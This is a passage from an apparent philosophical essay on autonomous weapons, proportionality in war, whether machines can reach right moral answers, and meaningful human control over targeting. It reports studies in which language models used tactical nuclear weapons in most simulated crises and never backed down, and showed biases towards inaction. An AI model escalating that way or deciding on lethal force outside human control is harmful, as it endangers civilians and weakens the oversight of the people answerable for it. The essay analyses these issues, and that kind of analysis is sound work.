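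Deciding which harms to count involves both law and values. At a meeting of experts on proportionality convened by the International Committee of the Red Cross, everyone agreed that ordinary fear and stress do not count, but they disagreed about lasting trauma. Some argued that bombing a target beside a kindergarten could traumatise the children for life and that commanders should take this into account. Others replied that the states that signed the 1977 protocol did not mean to include mental injury, and that nobody could predict it well enough. They also disagreed about illness. One expert thought it absurd to count the damage to a sewer pipe but ignore the children who fall ill when the broken pipe floods their kindergarten. If lasting trauma counts, the 30 deaths are only part of the harm to be weighed.

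The invaded country in the example is fighting for its people's lives, but also for its territory and independence, which are hard to convert into a number of lives. Kremnitzer's common unit makes the calculation possible partly by leaving these other goals out.

Claim A is plausible, at most, for the valuations. Of the four kinds of judgement that an attack may call for, it applies mainly to weighing lives and to mercy, and not at all to reading the facts. Even if no weight between 0.2 and 1 is uniquely right, it doesn't follow that every weight is acceptable. An officer who gave enemy civilians no weight at all would be making a mistake, and most people would not see it as a difference in taste.

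### Massacres and borderline cases

Hardly anyone disputes that it is wrong to massacre prisoners. Daniel Statman's research found little agreement about proportionality, but he says that when armies intentionally kill civilians, "everyone knows that's murder". His team also found that experts' judgements converge in extreme cases, when the harm to civilians is either tiny or enormous compared with the military value of the target.

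Agreement does not refute claim A any more than disagreement proves it. An expressivist can say that people agree massacre is wrong because nearly everyone shares a horror of it. Armies also have a selfish reason to condemn the killing of prisoners, since their own soldiers may be captured. The stronger objection is that many armies in history killed their captives with the approval of their commanders and of people at home, and if claim A is true, they made no objective mistake. Most of us think they did, and that the killings would have been wrong even if nobody had ever objected. An error theorist can answer that this conviction is the illusion that needs explaining, but anyone unwilling to give it up has to reject claim A as a claim about every moral question in war.

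They can still accept a more limited *mixed view*, on which only some of these questions have objectively right answers. "Excessive" would then work much like "bald". Some men are clearly bald and others clearly are not, but there is no exact number of hairs at which baldness begins. For the headquarters, a strike that kills one civilian would be clearly proportionate, a strike that kills 100,000 would be clearly excessive, and for some strikes in between there would be no objectively right answer. MacIntosh describes legal interpretation similarly. Several readings of a case may be defensible, but a reading that no statute or precedent can support is definitely wrong.

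A realist can accept the mixed view, which holds only that some verdicts in war are correct whatever people think and that others are not settled. Derek Parfit, for example, defended objective moral truths but also thought that many comparisons of value are imprecise. So accepting the mixed view does not require choosing between the five metaethical theories.

The mixed view risks saying there is "no right answer" to any question we find difficult, which is what Dworkin warned about. It needs a reason to say this of the headquarters strike but not of the massacre, and incommensurability provides one. Judging the strike means weighing lives against a military advantage, and there may be no exact rate of exchange between them. Judging the massacre requires no such weighing, because the prohibition on killing prisoners does not depend on how much an army would gain. Walzer's idea of supreme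 emergency is a problem for this distinction, since it allows the gain to matter even for a prohibition once the stakes are high enough. But such emergencies are very rare, and most massacres are not committed to prevent a catastrophe.

The legal rule may fit the mixed view better than it first appears. Statman and colleagues suggest that its drafters may have chosen the word "excessive" to forbid only extreme cases. They think courts should rarely convict soldiers for disproportionate attacks. They suggest that a state could refuse to carry out doubtful strikes in conflicts that do not threaten its existence, and rely on its best judgement in those that do. They recognise that restraint can also do moral harm if it lets an unjust enemy succeed or leaves civilians open to attack.

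Amichai Cohen, a law professor who also responded to the study, sees proportionality mainly as a duty of care rather than a limit on the number of deaths. He thinks a commander should gather information about nearby civilians, plan to reduce the harm, warn people unless a warning would ruin the operation, leave the decision to whoever knows most about the likely effects, and investigate afterwards if civilians die. According to Cohen, international courts have convicted few people of disproportionate attacks. In each case the attackers had not taken all the precautions they should have, and no court has convicted anyone merely because too many people died.

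Questions about care are often easier to answer than questions about numbers. An investigator can establish whether the commander asked who lived next door to the headquarters and whether anyone warned them. But deciding how much reconnaissance is enough when the opportunity will be gone tomorrow still requires weighing competing considerations, so Cohen's proposal leaves fewer questions unsettled but does not resolve them all.

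If the mixed view is right, claim A can support the contrary view only for the unsettled strikes, where no officer could claim to know the right answer. In all other cases the contrary view depends on claim B, so a machine would have to recognise a massacre, or recognise that destroying a headquarters is not worth a thousand lives, as reliably as a decent soldier does.

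## Could a machine find the right answers, and what would be left for a human?

Claim B is that a machine could in principle reach any right answer there is. This requires the machine to give the right verdict, but not to understand why the verdict is right. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, distinguishes full moral agents from "functionally moral systems" and notes that sceptics often leave unclear which of the two they think impossible.

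Some sceptics are clearly denying that machines can be full moral agents. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, argues that autonomous weapons are not full ethical agents because their coding restricts them. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine can never be held morally responsible for its outputs. Both claims could be true even of a weapon that spared everyone it should.

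### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks robots could be more humane than soldiers, and he has tried to show how. He and his laboratory at Georgia Tech built a prototype "ethical governor", named after James Watt's device for keeping a steam engine within safe limits. Arkin's governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that would carry it out.

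1. The sensors classify the target, with a degree of certainty. If the certainty is below a threshold that people set before the mission, the weapon does not fire.
2. The governor checks every prohibition in force, such as the ban on attacking hospitals. One violation blocks the attack.
3. It looks for an order that requires the attack, such as "engage enemy convoys". If there is none, the weapon holds fire, even if the attack would be lawful.
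4. It searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that neutralises the target with the least harm to civilians and buildings.
5. It compares that harm with the importance of the target, using a table. If the harm is too great, it tries a less powerful weapon, and if nothing passes, it blocks the attack.

Arkin's team tried this on a simulated drone. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as cultural property. In the other, an enemy convoy was near a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor rejected weapon release points that would have damaged either building and chose one that might kill the people in the taxi.

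The simulation tested whether the governor follows its rules, but it gave the governor the answers to the difficult parts. The simulator identified everything for the drone, and Arkin says that accurate identification in real war is a major assumption of his work. The table in step 5 rated targets from 1 to 5 and harm as none, low, medium or high. The convoy was a level 2 target, for which the table allowed low harm and forbade medium harm. A person had to choose those values, which Arkin calls purely hypothetical. The governor therefore cannot work out how many civilian deaths a target is worth and only applies the answer people have given it.

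Scharre feared that a machine would have shot the girl with the goats because she was a lawful target. Under step 3, Arkin's governor would have held its fire unless an order required attacks on people who spot for the enemy. With such an order in force, only a separate rule about children would have saved her in these five steps.

The governor is one part of a larger design. According to MountainRunner's *Implementation of ethical controls on robots*, Arkin's original report also recommended building ethical constraints into a robot's behaviour from the start, and giving the robot "affective functions" that would serve some of the purposes guilt serves in people.

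Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that such machines could outdo soldiers. They would lack fear and anger, could carry sensors that see through walls, and could combine more information than a person can in the time available. They could also report abuses by the soldiers beside them, which might discourage some. They need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin thinks this probably contributed to the Vincennes disaster, and it would explain why the crew reported a climbing airliner as descending.

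Arkin's evidence on soldiers is strong. In a 2006 US military survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, 17% agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents, and those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated noncombatants. About three in ten had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond, despite their training. The survey shows how low the human standard is, but not that a machine can meet it. Arkin says it is too early to tell whether his project will succeed.

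He argued that revenge, the lust for power and other motives for killing civilians are alien to artificial intelligence and likely to remain so. That was reasonable when programmers wrote a robot's rules by hand, but it is less convincing for systems that learn from what people have written and done, because that material includes many examples of revenge.

### Law as a program

MacIntosh thinks the moral part of the problem is easier to automate than perception. A program can diagnose an illness from a list of symptoms, but it is much harder to build one that can see a patient is in pain. He imagines a "WebGeneral" that asks platoon leaders about the risk to soldiers and civilians and the importance of the target, and then authorises or refuses the mission. He expects this to be easier to build than a robot private, which would have to recognise things on a battlefield.

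He distinguishes two conceptions of law. On the *rote* conception, law is a set of clear rules that officials apply literally and without exception. A machine suits this well because it has no favourites and does not get tired, and its programmers can take their time while others check for bias. On the *deliberation* conception, law is a continuing argument about inherently ambiguous rules, such as the ban on "excessive" civilian harm.

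MacIntosh thinks a machine could handle even deliberation. It would pick at random one of the readings that the parties propose and search past cases for statements that support it. If it found none, it would try another reading. Someone who did not know that the reading was chosen at random might find the judgment perfectly plausible. He concludes that machines can produce good enough law, partly because law is never better than good enough.

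This is more persuasive for a court than for a weapon, because people killed in a strike cannot appeal. If "excessive" and "not excessive" are both defensible readings of a strike, a machine that picks between them at random may bomb one neighbourhood and spare an identical one. Programmers could make it stick to its first reading, but then one random choice would decide every later case of the same kind. They could also tell it to hold fire whenever the readings conflict, but then the programmers would have chosen to favour civilians over military advantage.

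MacIntosh also sees that obeying the law is not enough. He says that knowing what law is includes knowing that one should sometimes break it, so a machine that took full part in law would need morality too. He is optimistic for several reasons. A machine would need only the morality of its own job, as a private needs less than a general. It might learn by copying our moral reflexes, even if nobody could describe them. And programmers could write rules for finding the right rules, because the main principles that philosophers propose, such as respecting rights or maximising happiness, mostly agree about what to do. These principles do agree about massacring prisoners, but they are much less likely to agree about the headquarters strike, where an officer would most want help.

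### Can anyone write morality down?

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that a machine can neither exercise moral judgement nor kill for the right reasons. Philosophical Disquisitions sets out the objection about moral judgement.

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that someone could write it out in advance as rules that give the right verdict in every case.
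2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

The second premise draws on John McDowell's 1979 argument that however subtle a moral code is, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgement depends on general principles at all. The fact that a man is running away usually counts against shooting him, for instance, but not if he is running towards a machine gun.

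Purves and colleagues leave open whether what judgement needs besides rules might be consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust principles and intuitions until they fit together. They think computers can't have any of these, partly because the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that no list of instructions can capture the unspoken know-how behind human decisions. They claim this holds for every future form of AI.

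Philosophical Disquisitions objected in 2015 that a programmer need not supply the principles. In machine learning, people can give a program many examples with the right verdicts, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its verdicts match theirs. Nobody writes the rule the program ends up following, and usually nobody can state it. Schieman's small son will learn what "strictly necessary" means in a roughly similar way.

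Whether this answers the objection depends on what "codifiable" means. If it means that someone can state the principles, the first premise is false, because a system that learns from examples doesn't need stated principles. If it means that some computation, however complicated, could give the right verdicts, the first premise is true, since a trained network is still a computation. But then the second premise implies that no computation could match a good person's verdicts, and McDowell's point about rulebooks does not show that. Showing it would require a theory of the mind like Dreyfus's, and computers have since learned much know-how that nobody wrote down for them, including how to hold a conversation. The objection therefore holds against Arkin's governor as a complete moral judge but is weak against systems that learn.

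*Future Warfare and Responsibility Management in the AI-based Military Decision-making Process* (Nalin and Tripodi, 2023) compares writing principles into a machine with letting it learn from human conduct, and finds both flawed. Written principles stay fixed, while people's moral views develop over a lifetime, and a machine that learns from people also learns their mistakes. Arkin's survey figures are a good reason not to train a weapon on whatever soldiers do.

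It is also hard to check what the machine has learned. With no rules to inspect, testers can only try cases and count mistakes. Suppose the machine's true error rate is *p*. The chance that it makes no mistakes in *n* independent test cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a flawless test to be good evidence that the rate is below *p*, this chance should be small, say 5%, which requires roughly

*n* = 3/*p*

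To show that a weapon makes fewer than one moral mistake in 1,000 attacks, testers would need about 3,000 cases without a mistake. They would also need to know the right verdict in each, and the cases would have to resemble those the weapon will meet. Testers could write 3,000 clear cases, with surrendering soldiers and marked ambulances, but they would have no agreed verdicts for cases like the headquarters strike, because the experts Statman's team surveyed disagreed widely about the limit.

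### What language models do

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are a natural test case for machine moral judgement because they have learned from a great deal of human writing about right and wrong.

Dillion and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, asked Americans to rate answers to moral dilemmas. The raters found advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than that of The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column. The study measured how good the advice seemed to the public, and a fluent writer with poor judgement might also do well.

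*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared how several models and 285 Americans responded to 22 moral dilemmas. When following a moral rule conflicted with producing the better outcome, the models were more inclined than the people to recommend doing nothing. In a second study, with 474 people, most of the models, unlike the people, were also biased towards answering "no", so rewording the question could flip their advice. A targeting system with the same bias might answer "no" to both "Should we attack?" and "Should we hold fire?"

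Even without a theory of moral truth, we can see that something is wrong with such a system. But the researchers think the biases probably come from the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, so different training might remove them. The study is therefore good evidence against trusting those models but weak evidence against claim B, which is about what machines could do in principle.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of them. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever gave way or withdrew, even under acute pressure.

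Payne's design has no human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play through a fictional US-China crisis and compared them with language models that simulated the same teams. The models' choices broadly matched the experts' but could be more aggressive. The results changed with the choice of model and the instructions, but telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

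Neither game had real victims, and a model that plays a ruthless leader may only be continuing the kind of story it was given. Developers have since released newer models. Even so, models that were too reluctant to act in one kind of study readily escalated in the other, so a good score on a moral test is a poor guide to how a model would behave in a war.

### Whose decision is it?

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, argues that better models would not help, because the project rests on a misunderstanding of ethics. He imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma. With further treatment the father would probably live another decade in poorer health, and without it his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that has learned from ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it recommends, and sleeps well. Sparrow compares him with Brian, who uses an app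 to work out the cost of a mortgage.

Nobody minds Brian trusting his app, but Adam seems shallow. Sparrow argues that anyone could do Brian's sum for him, whereas Adam's decision and any remorse that follows belong to Adam. He adds that moral advice gets much of its weight from the life and character of the person who gives it. A machine has no such life, so he thinks that no collection of ethical answers could teach it ethics.

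The example depends heavily on Adam being a son. An officer who weighs the headquarters strike holds a post that another officer may take over at the end of the shift. We would want both officers to make the same decision, which makes the officer a little more like Brian. Sparrow's point is more convincing about mercy, since nobody can be merciful on someone else's behalf.

The source of a verdict does not make it false either. Sparrow remarks that the same sentiment can be profound from a moral exemplar and banal on a tea towel, but "do not shoot the child" would be correct from either. He accepts that engineers can build machines that make better or worse choices by some standard, but concludes that the ethics in those choices belongs to the designers and users. This conclusion is compatible with claim B and gives a reason to want an answerable human even if claim B is true.

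### Four cases

What is left for a human depends on how claims A and B turn out.

| | The human as fail-safe | The human as moral agent |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers exist and machines can reach them | Still useful against breakdowns | Can no longer claim better judgement, but may still be needed to answer for the attack |
| Right answers exist and machines cannot reach them | Catches moral mistakes as well as factual ones | Has the strongest case, if people do reach the answers |
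| There are no right answers | Checks against facts, orders and law | Chooses, and answers for the choice |
| Some questions have right answers and others do not | Can catch moral mistakes only on the settled questions | Judges the settled questions and chooses on the rest |

Even if a machine can find the right moral answers, it may not do so yet, and somebody has to check that it does. Once it is clearly better than people at moral judgment, an operator who overrules it for moral reasons will usually be making a mistake, like a chess player who corrects a modern program. The arguments for human involvement based on responsibility, respect and acting for the right reasons would still apply, because none of them depends on the machine judging badly.

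Most defenders of the centaur model have the second case in mind, but even if machines judge badly, their argument works only if people do better overall. Philosophical Disquisitions gives the hypothetical example of a soldier who always knows when an attack would be right but picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine that has no moral judgement but picks the wrong target only 5% of the time. In 1,000 attacks, the soldier would make 200 wrongful ones and the machine 50. The obvious remedy is to let the machine identify targets while a person judges whether to attack them, but this works only if the person does not overrule the machine's correct identifications.

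If there are no right answers, training a machine means copying somebody's preferences, and it matters whose. In the experiment by Statman's team, Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers did. An army that bought its targeting software abroad could acquire another country's view of what a civilian life is worth without anyone deciding to adopt it.

The fourth case fits the mixed view, which is the most plausible reading of the evidence on proportionality. This view suggests having a machine block what is clearly forbidden, as Arkin's governor does, and leaving contested judgments about proportionality to a person. Sparrow points out that some critics doubt whether a machine could recognise an ethical dilemma in order to ask for help. Engineers could partly avoid that problem by having the machine refer every attack that might kill a civilian to a person, though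 in a fast battle that person may not have time to answer.

### What counts as an error

A human fail-safe has to notice when the machine is wrong, which is possible only if the machine's answers can be wrong. If moral questions in war have no right answers, one might conclude that the human has no moral errors to catch.

Most of the failures that matter are errors of fact, and they would be errors whatever the truth about morality. The object on the Patriot crews' screens was an aircraft, not a missile, and no missiles were flying towards the Soviet Union during Petrov's shift.

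The commander's intent is another standard. Nalin and Tripodi describe a loitering munition on its way to destroy a radar station when a car with a family in it drives past. The weapon is following its program, but if the commander ordered the attack on the assumption that no civilians were near, the attack no longer matches his intent. An operator who sees the car can call off the attack on that ground alone. Similarly, suppose a commander accepts 30 expected deaths in the headquarters strike, and then 40 evacuees move in next door. An operator can see that the attack now exceeds the commander's limit without knowing whether 30 was the right limit.

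This standard has gaps. No commander had thought about a girl with goats, so his intent might not have settled whether to spare her. An operator can guess what the commander would have wanted, but sometimes there is no fact about that either. Worse, the commander may intend a crime. An operator who checked only whether a weapon followed its orders would have no reason to stop a massacre that the orders required. The law of war covers that case. It is also a standard that people made, and they can apply it without settling any question in metaethics. So the fail-safe role remains in all four cases, but whether a human should fill it still depends on the performance claim.

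### Choosing without a right answer

The absence of a right answer may be an argument for a human moral agent, even though the human can no longer claim to be better at finding one. When a question has a right answer, it makes sense to give it to whoever is most likely to get it right. But when several answers are acceptable and none is correct, somebody has to choose one. The people affected by the choice can then reasonably ask who made it, why, and whether that person should keep the job, and a machine cannot give them a satisfactory answer to any of these questions.

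Sison and Redín (2021) argue in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)* that a machine can select the means to a goal that its algorithm fixes, but not the goal itself. This limit doesn't matter in chess, because the goal is always to win. But it could keep a machine from finding the right answers in war, because deciding how much an enemy civilian's life should count against a soldier's is much closer to setting a goal.

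The argument cannot rest on claim A in its sweeping form, because if no moral question has a right answer, the moral claim "Someone must answer for this" is not objectively true either. Sparrow similarly notes in a footnote that if ethics has no right or wrong answers, there can be nothing wrong with deferring to others, or with doing anything else. The argument works on the mixed view, where the weights are open but the duty to answer for killing people is fixed. An expressivist could also keep that duty as a commitment without claiming that it is a fact.

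One reply is that the human's choice is then as arbitrary as the machine's. If a soldier's life could reasonably count for anything between 0.2 and 1 of a civilian's, an officer's choice of 0.5 is no better justified than a number picked at random.

The reply is correct about the number. But a choice can also be arbitrary because nobody takes responsibility for it, and the officer's choice is not arbitrary in that way. He can explain which considerations moved him, apply the same weight to his own side's civilians, and lose his command if his superiors find his reasons unacceptable. Parliaments choose tax rates in this way, and people would object to a lottery even though no rate is uniquely correct.

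The reply is stronger against leaving the choice to whichever officer is on duty. To the people who live next to the headquarters, it is arbitrary if they survive under one officer and die under another. A machine that used a single weight, chosen and published by a government, would treat them more consistently. The argument therefore gives clearer support for having a human set the values than for having one approve each attack.

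In 2014 a commission chaired by David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, concluded that programmers could not make autonomous weapons for ground operations comply with the Geneva Conventions. By June 2026 he had changed his mind. In Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code*, he proposes that commanders assign explicit weights to military effect, civilian harm and other considerations, and that the system log them. The commander who set the weights would be accountable for the machine's mistakes. Omand thinks these choices would be easier to trace than a decision someone made in three seconds under fire. He offers no test results and does not claim that the machine would be a moral agent.

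His proposal relies on recent AI, which learns from examples, to handle situations that nobody could write rules for. It also relies on explicit weights, so that a commander can know what he is answering for, and the two are hard to combine. Arkin's governor has a table that anyone can read, but it has only the rules that people gave it. A language model can respond to situations that nobody listed, but it has no setting marked "value of a civilian life", and rewording a question may change its answer. A commander could fairly answer for weights he chose, but it would be much less fair to blame him for one that the system had learned from its examples without anyone knowing.

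## Can one person be both fail-safe and moral agent?

One person can fill both roles when there is one weapon to watch and enough time. The officer who steered his weapon away from the Serbian church filled both, with his crew's help. The same picture showed him the mistake and why it mattered, so he could judge the target and stop the attack within seconds.

The two roles conflict when one operator handles many attacks. Suppose he reviews 40 proposed attacks in an eight-hour shift, and the machine makes a serious mistake in one proposal out of 1,000. As a fail-safe, he will see a serious mistake about once in 25 shifts, and the rest of the time he mostly has to stay alert, which people do badly. As a moral agent, he has to consider all 40 attacks, with at most 12 minutes for each. Weeks of uneventful shifts teach him to approve proposals, when he should be weighing the lives at stake in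 each one.

The two roles also need different kinds of thinking. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argues that training can speed up rule-of-thumb responses, as when fighter pilots practise for combat, but that careful deliberation cannot go faster. An operator can practise stopping a weapon until he does it almost by reflex, but he cannot learn to weigh 30 civilian deaths against the value of destroying a headquarters that way. A commander with time, maps and legal advisers may therefore make that judgement better beforehand.

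Someone who has just decided that an attack is justified may also be slow to see evidence against it, as the Vincennes crew seem to have been. That is a reason to have a second person act as fail-safe. This person has to know what the commander assumed when approving the attack, and needs the authority to stop it if an assumption turns out to be false. Checking only for malfunctions is not enough, because the weapon over Kosovo was flying correctly, and a technician who checked nothing else would have let it hit the church.

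### Moral decisions made in advance

In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) argue that a machine may carry out a moral decision that people have already made, but must not make one itself. They define a moral decision broadly, as one that affects human values such as life, safety and privacy. They distinguish *prior control*, which people exercise before the moral problem arises, from *realtime control*, which people exercise at the moment it arises.

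Prior control gives people time to think, but the earlier they decide, the less they know about the situation in which the weapon will be used. Realtime control can give them the current facts but perhaps only seconds to consider them. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible beforehand and keeping realtime control for last-minute changes.

A guided torpedo suits this approach because its crew chose the target before launch. A naval mine that explodes when it detects the sound of a certain kind of ship is a less clear case, and an uncrewed vessel ordered to neutralise any contact it classifies as a threat is harder still. Van Diggelen and colleagues admit that there is no sharp boundary between carrying out a moral decision and making one, and they leave experts to judge how much freedom a machine has in interpreting its orders. The vessel seems to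 have a good deal of freedom, because working out who is a threat is part of what a human moral agent is supposed to do.

Sometimes the most important fact is unknown until the last moment. Van Diggelen and colleagues retell an American colonel's example from Afghanistan, in which Taliban fighters shoot at soldiers from the roof of a small block of flats. The soldiers can destroy the building, go in after the fighters or withdraw, and they do not know whether families are inside. Even if a commander had already forbidden shelling occupied buildings, the soldiers would still have to decide how sure they must be that this one is empty.

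Van Diggelen and colleagues also had eight soldiers work with simulated, unarmed robot dogs in virtual reality. Several thought human control was important but did not want to approve many of the robots' actions. Participants also felt less in control when they did not know what a robot was doing out of sight. A test with eight people cannot establish much, but it suggests a difficulty with deciding in advance, which reduces the number of approvals but also means that people see less of what the robot does.

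### The advance control directive

Devitt proposes a written form for such a decision, the *advance control directive*, which would govern an autonomous system during a period when no human can intervene. She models it on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves. The advance control directive would describe the system and its weak points, the missions and conditions covered, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, and who is responsible for what. The system would also have to keep records for later review.

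Before signing, the commander would rehearse the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts. Devitt wants these rehearsals to run at a speed people can follow, slowed down for a cyber defence that acts faster than anyone can think and sped up for an undersea patrol on which almost nothing happens.

Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent is discouraging. There is much evidence that care directives have little connection with the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and it is very hard to discuss in enough depth what may happen. She replies that engineers can limit a machine to a few functions that people can plan for. But the comparison is also weak because a doctor or relative at the bedside can see whether a care directive fits the case, whereas nobody can make that check once the weapon is out of contact.

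Devitt also cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster. Many Western armies try to avoid such plans through *mission command*, in which a leader sets the purpose and the acceptable risk and trusts subordinates to decide how to proceed. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, which has the same main title as Devitt's chapter, want to use mission command as a model for working with robots. They think that "control" fits simple machines that people micromanage, and that people will increasingly command robots instead.

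Australian military doctrine distinguishes command, which includes responsibility, authority and accountability, from control, which is about seeing that orders are carried out. On that division, the moral agent's work is mostly command and the fail-safe's is mostly control. But mission command depends on subordinates who understand the purpose of a mission and use their initiative when the plan stops making sense. Hepworth and colleagues rate several principles of mission command as only partly applicable to machines. Devitt expects orders for machines to be more detailed than orders for people, with many more contingencies worked out beforehand. Such orders could fail for the same reason the plan at Goose Green did.

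Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, defends advance decisions on philosophical grounds. He distinguishes "will-extending" systems, which extend their users' wills, from "will-offloading" systems, which replace them. He argues that even a weapon nobody can recall may extend a commander's will, provided the commander has limited its targets and conditions of use, and that the commander then keeps both control and responsibility.

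In practice, the difference looks like one of degree. A munition set to destroy any radar in an empty stretch of desert during the next 20 minutes clearly extends the commander's will. If it is set to find and attack anything hostile in a province over the next nine hours, the commander has left most of the choice to the machine.

### Control that depends on the weapon

Amoroso and Tamburrini divide the human's job into three roles. The *fail-safe actor* prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive harm. The *accountability attractor* makes it possible to hold someone criminally responsible if the weapon's actions break the law. The *moral agency enactor* ensures that a person, not a machine, makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

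This separates judging an attack from answering for it, which Scharre's moral agent combines. An officer who has agreed to answer for everything a weapon does may never have judged any single attack.

Amoroso and Tamburrini want people to fill all three roles for every weapon, but they think that the control this requires depends on the weapon and its mission. They adapt a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, which runs from the most human control to the least:

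1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a human chooses one.
3. A program selects the target and a human must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a human supervises and can stop it.
5. A program selects and attacks targets without further human involvement, following goals that people set before launch.

By default, a human would choose the target, as in levels 1 and 2. States could agree on exceptions after considering what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. Supervision (level 4) might be enough for a purely defensive system that shoots down shells. Approval (level 3) might be enough for a planned strike, because people have already chosen the target and the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. It might also be enough for attacks on crewed targets where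 there are no civilians, such as on the high seas. Weapons that can learn, swarm or loiter are less predictable, which is a reason to control them more strictly.

They rule out level 5 unless the limits on time and area are so tight that a human has in effect chosen the target. A salvo of missiles fired at a particular line of tanks meets this condition, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. They are more doubtful about the British Brimstone missile, which can search for targets inside a "kill box" that an operator has marked out. An early version could work only this way. It did not meet the rules of engagement for Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had it modified to let a person pick the target with a laser.

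Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal conflicts with the Dutch government's view that commanders can exercise meaningful control at the planning stage. They think this can work for targets that people have located in advance, but not for targets that turn up during the mission. Their default rule also has a drawback, because it requires one person to be fail-safe, judge and answerable party when there is least time.

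### A radar hunter over a rural district

The Israeli Harpy NG can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours. Suppose a commander launches a munition of this type at six in the morning to hunt mobile air-defence radars in a rural district. At eleven, a crew parks its radar truck beside a school and switches the radar on.

Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal, nearly everything about this mission calls for strict control. The weapon is offensive, nobody has located its targets yet, the radar has a crew, and civilians live in the district. The munition loiters for hours and can sense little of what surrounds a signal. A person therefore has to choose each target. When the munition detects the radar, an operator looks at the picture, sees the school and declines to attack.

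This rule requires a working link and a good enough picture. If the enemy jams the link, the munition cannot attack. The operator may also need longer to decide than the radar crew needs to switch off and drive away. Jamming is likely to be heaviest around air defences, so the rule would limit the weapon most where commanders most want to use it.

Under Devitt's proposal, the commander would have settled these questions beforehand. The directive might allow attacks only on sources emitting the signals of two types of radar inside the district. It might forbid any attack within 500 metres of the schools and hospitals on a list, and require the munition to shut down after three hours, when the commander's information would be out of date. The munition would have stopped searching at nine. Even with a longer time limit, it would not have attacked the truck at eleven because the nearby school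 was on the list. These limits work without a link, and the commander could take days to set them.

Now suppose that at seven, families fleeing the fighting take shelter in a barn, and half an hour later a radar truck parks outside. The attack meets every condition in the directive, and nobody is watching. An operator with a good picture might have seen the families.

Devitt does not claim that a directive would make such an attack acceptable. She argues only that if using a weapon that chooses its own targets is justified in a particular case, the weapon ought to have a directive. Her less controversial examples include robots that look for trapped miners and torpedoes sent to disable a ship.

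An army could combine the two arrangements. The directive would exclude many attacks, and the operator would check whether the commander's assumptions still held for the rest. If the directive removed 30 of the 40 proposals in the earlier example, the operator would have 48 minutes for each remaining one instead of 12. The commander would do most of the weighing, but the operator could still withhold an attack. This seems the best way to divide the roles, because each person does the part they have the time or information to do. The commander would still have to decide what happens when the link fails, and for a district where people live, the safest choice is no attack.

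### Tracking and tracing

Whether such an arrangement amounts to meaningful human control depends on what control is. The most influential philosophical account is Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). It builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous weapon as part of the process through which people act, and derive two conditions for meaningful human control.

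*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. Whether it does so depends partly on how it would act in other circumstances. A munition that destroys a radar in an empty field may have done what its commander wanted, but it meets the condition only if it would have held fire had there been children next to the radar, since the commander has a reason to spare them.

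Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the point with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well because most of the wolves had snow behind them, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A munition that responds only to a radar signal has a similar fault. A long record of good strikes is weak evidence of tracking unless it includes cases in which the weapon correctly held fire.

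*Tracing* requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, who can understand its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also be able to understand that others may rightly blame them, or react to them morally in other ways, for those effects. Responsibility can trace back to an earlier choice, as it does when someone chooses to drink and then causes harm while drunk.

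On this account, nobody has to make a decision at the moment of attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven still doubt that ordinary targeting procedures are enough, because commanders may not understand the weapons well. An attack can also be under human control and still be wrong. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of the weapon, and is guilty for that reason.

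They describe a case in which every post is filled but nobody has control. The programmers know the machine's limits but assume the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the machine can do. No one person both knows the machine's limits and feels responsible for its use, so the tracing condition fails and there is a responsibility gap.

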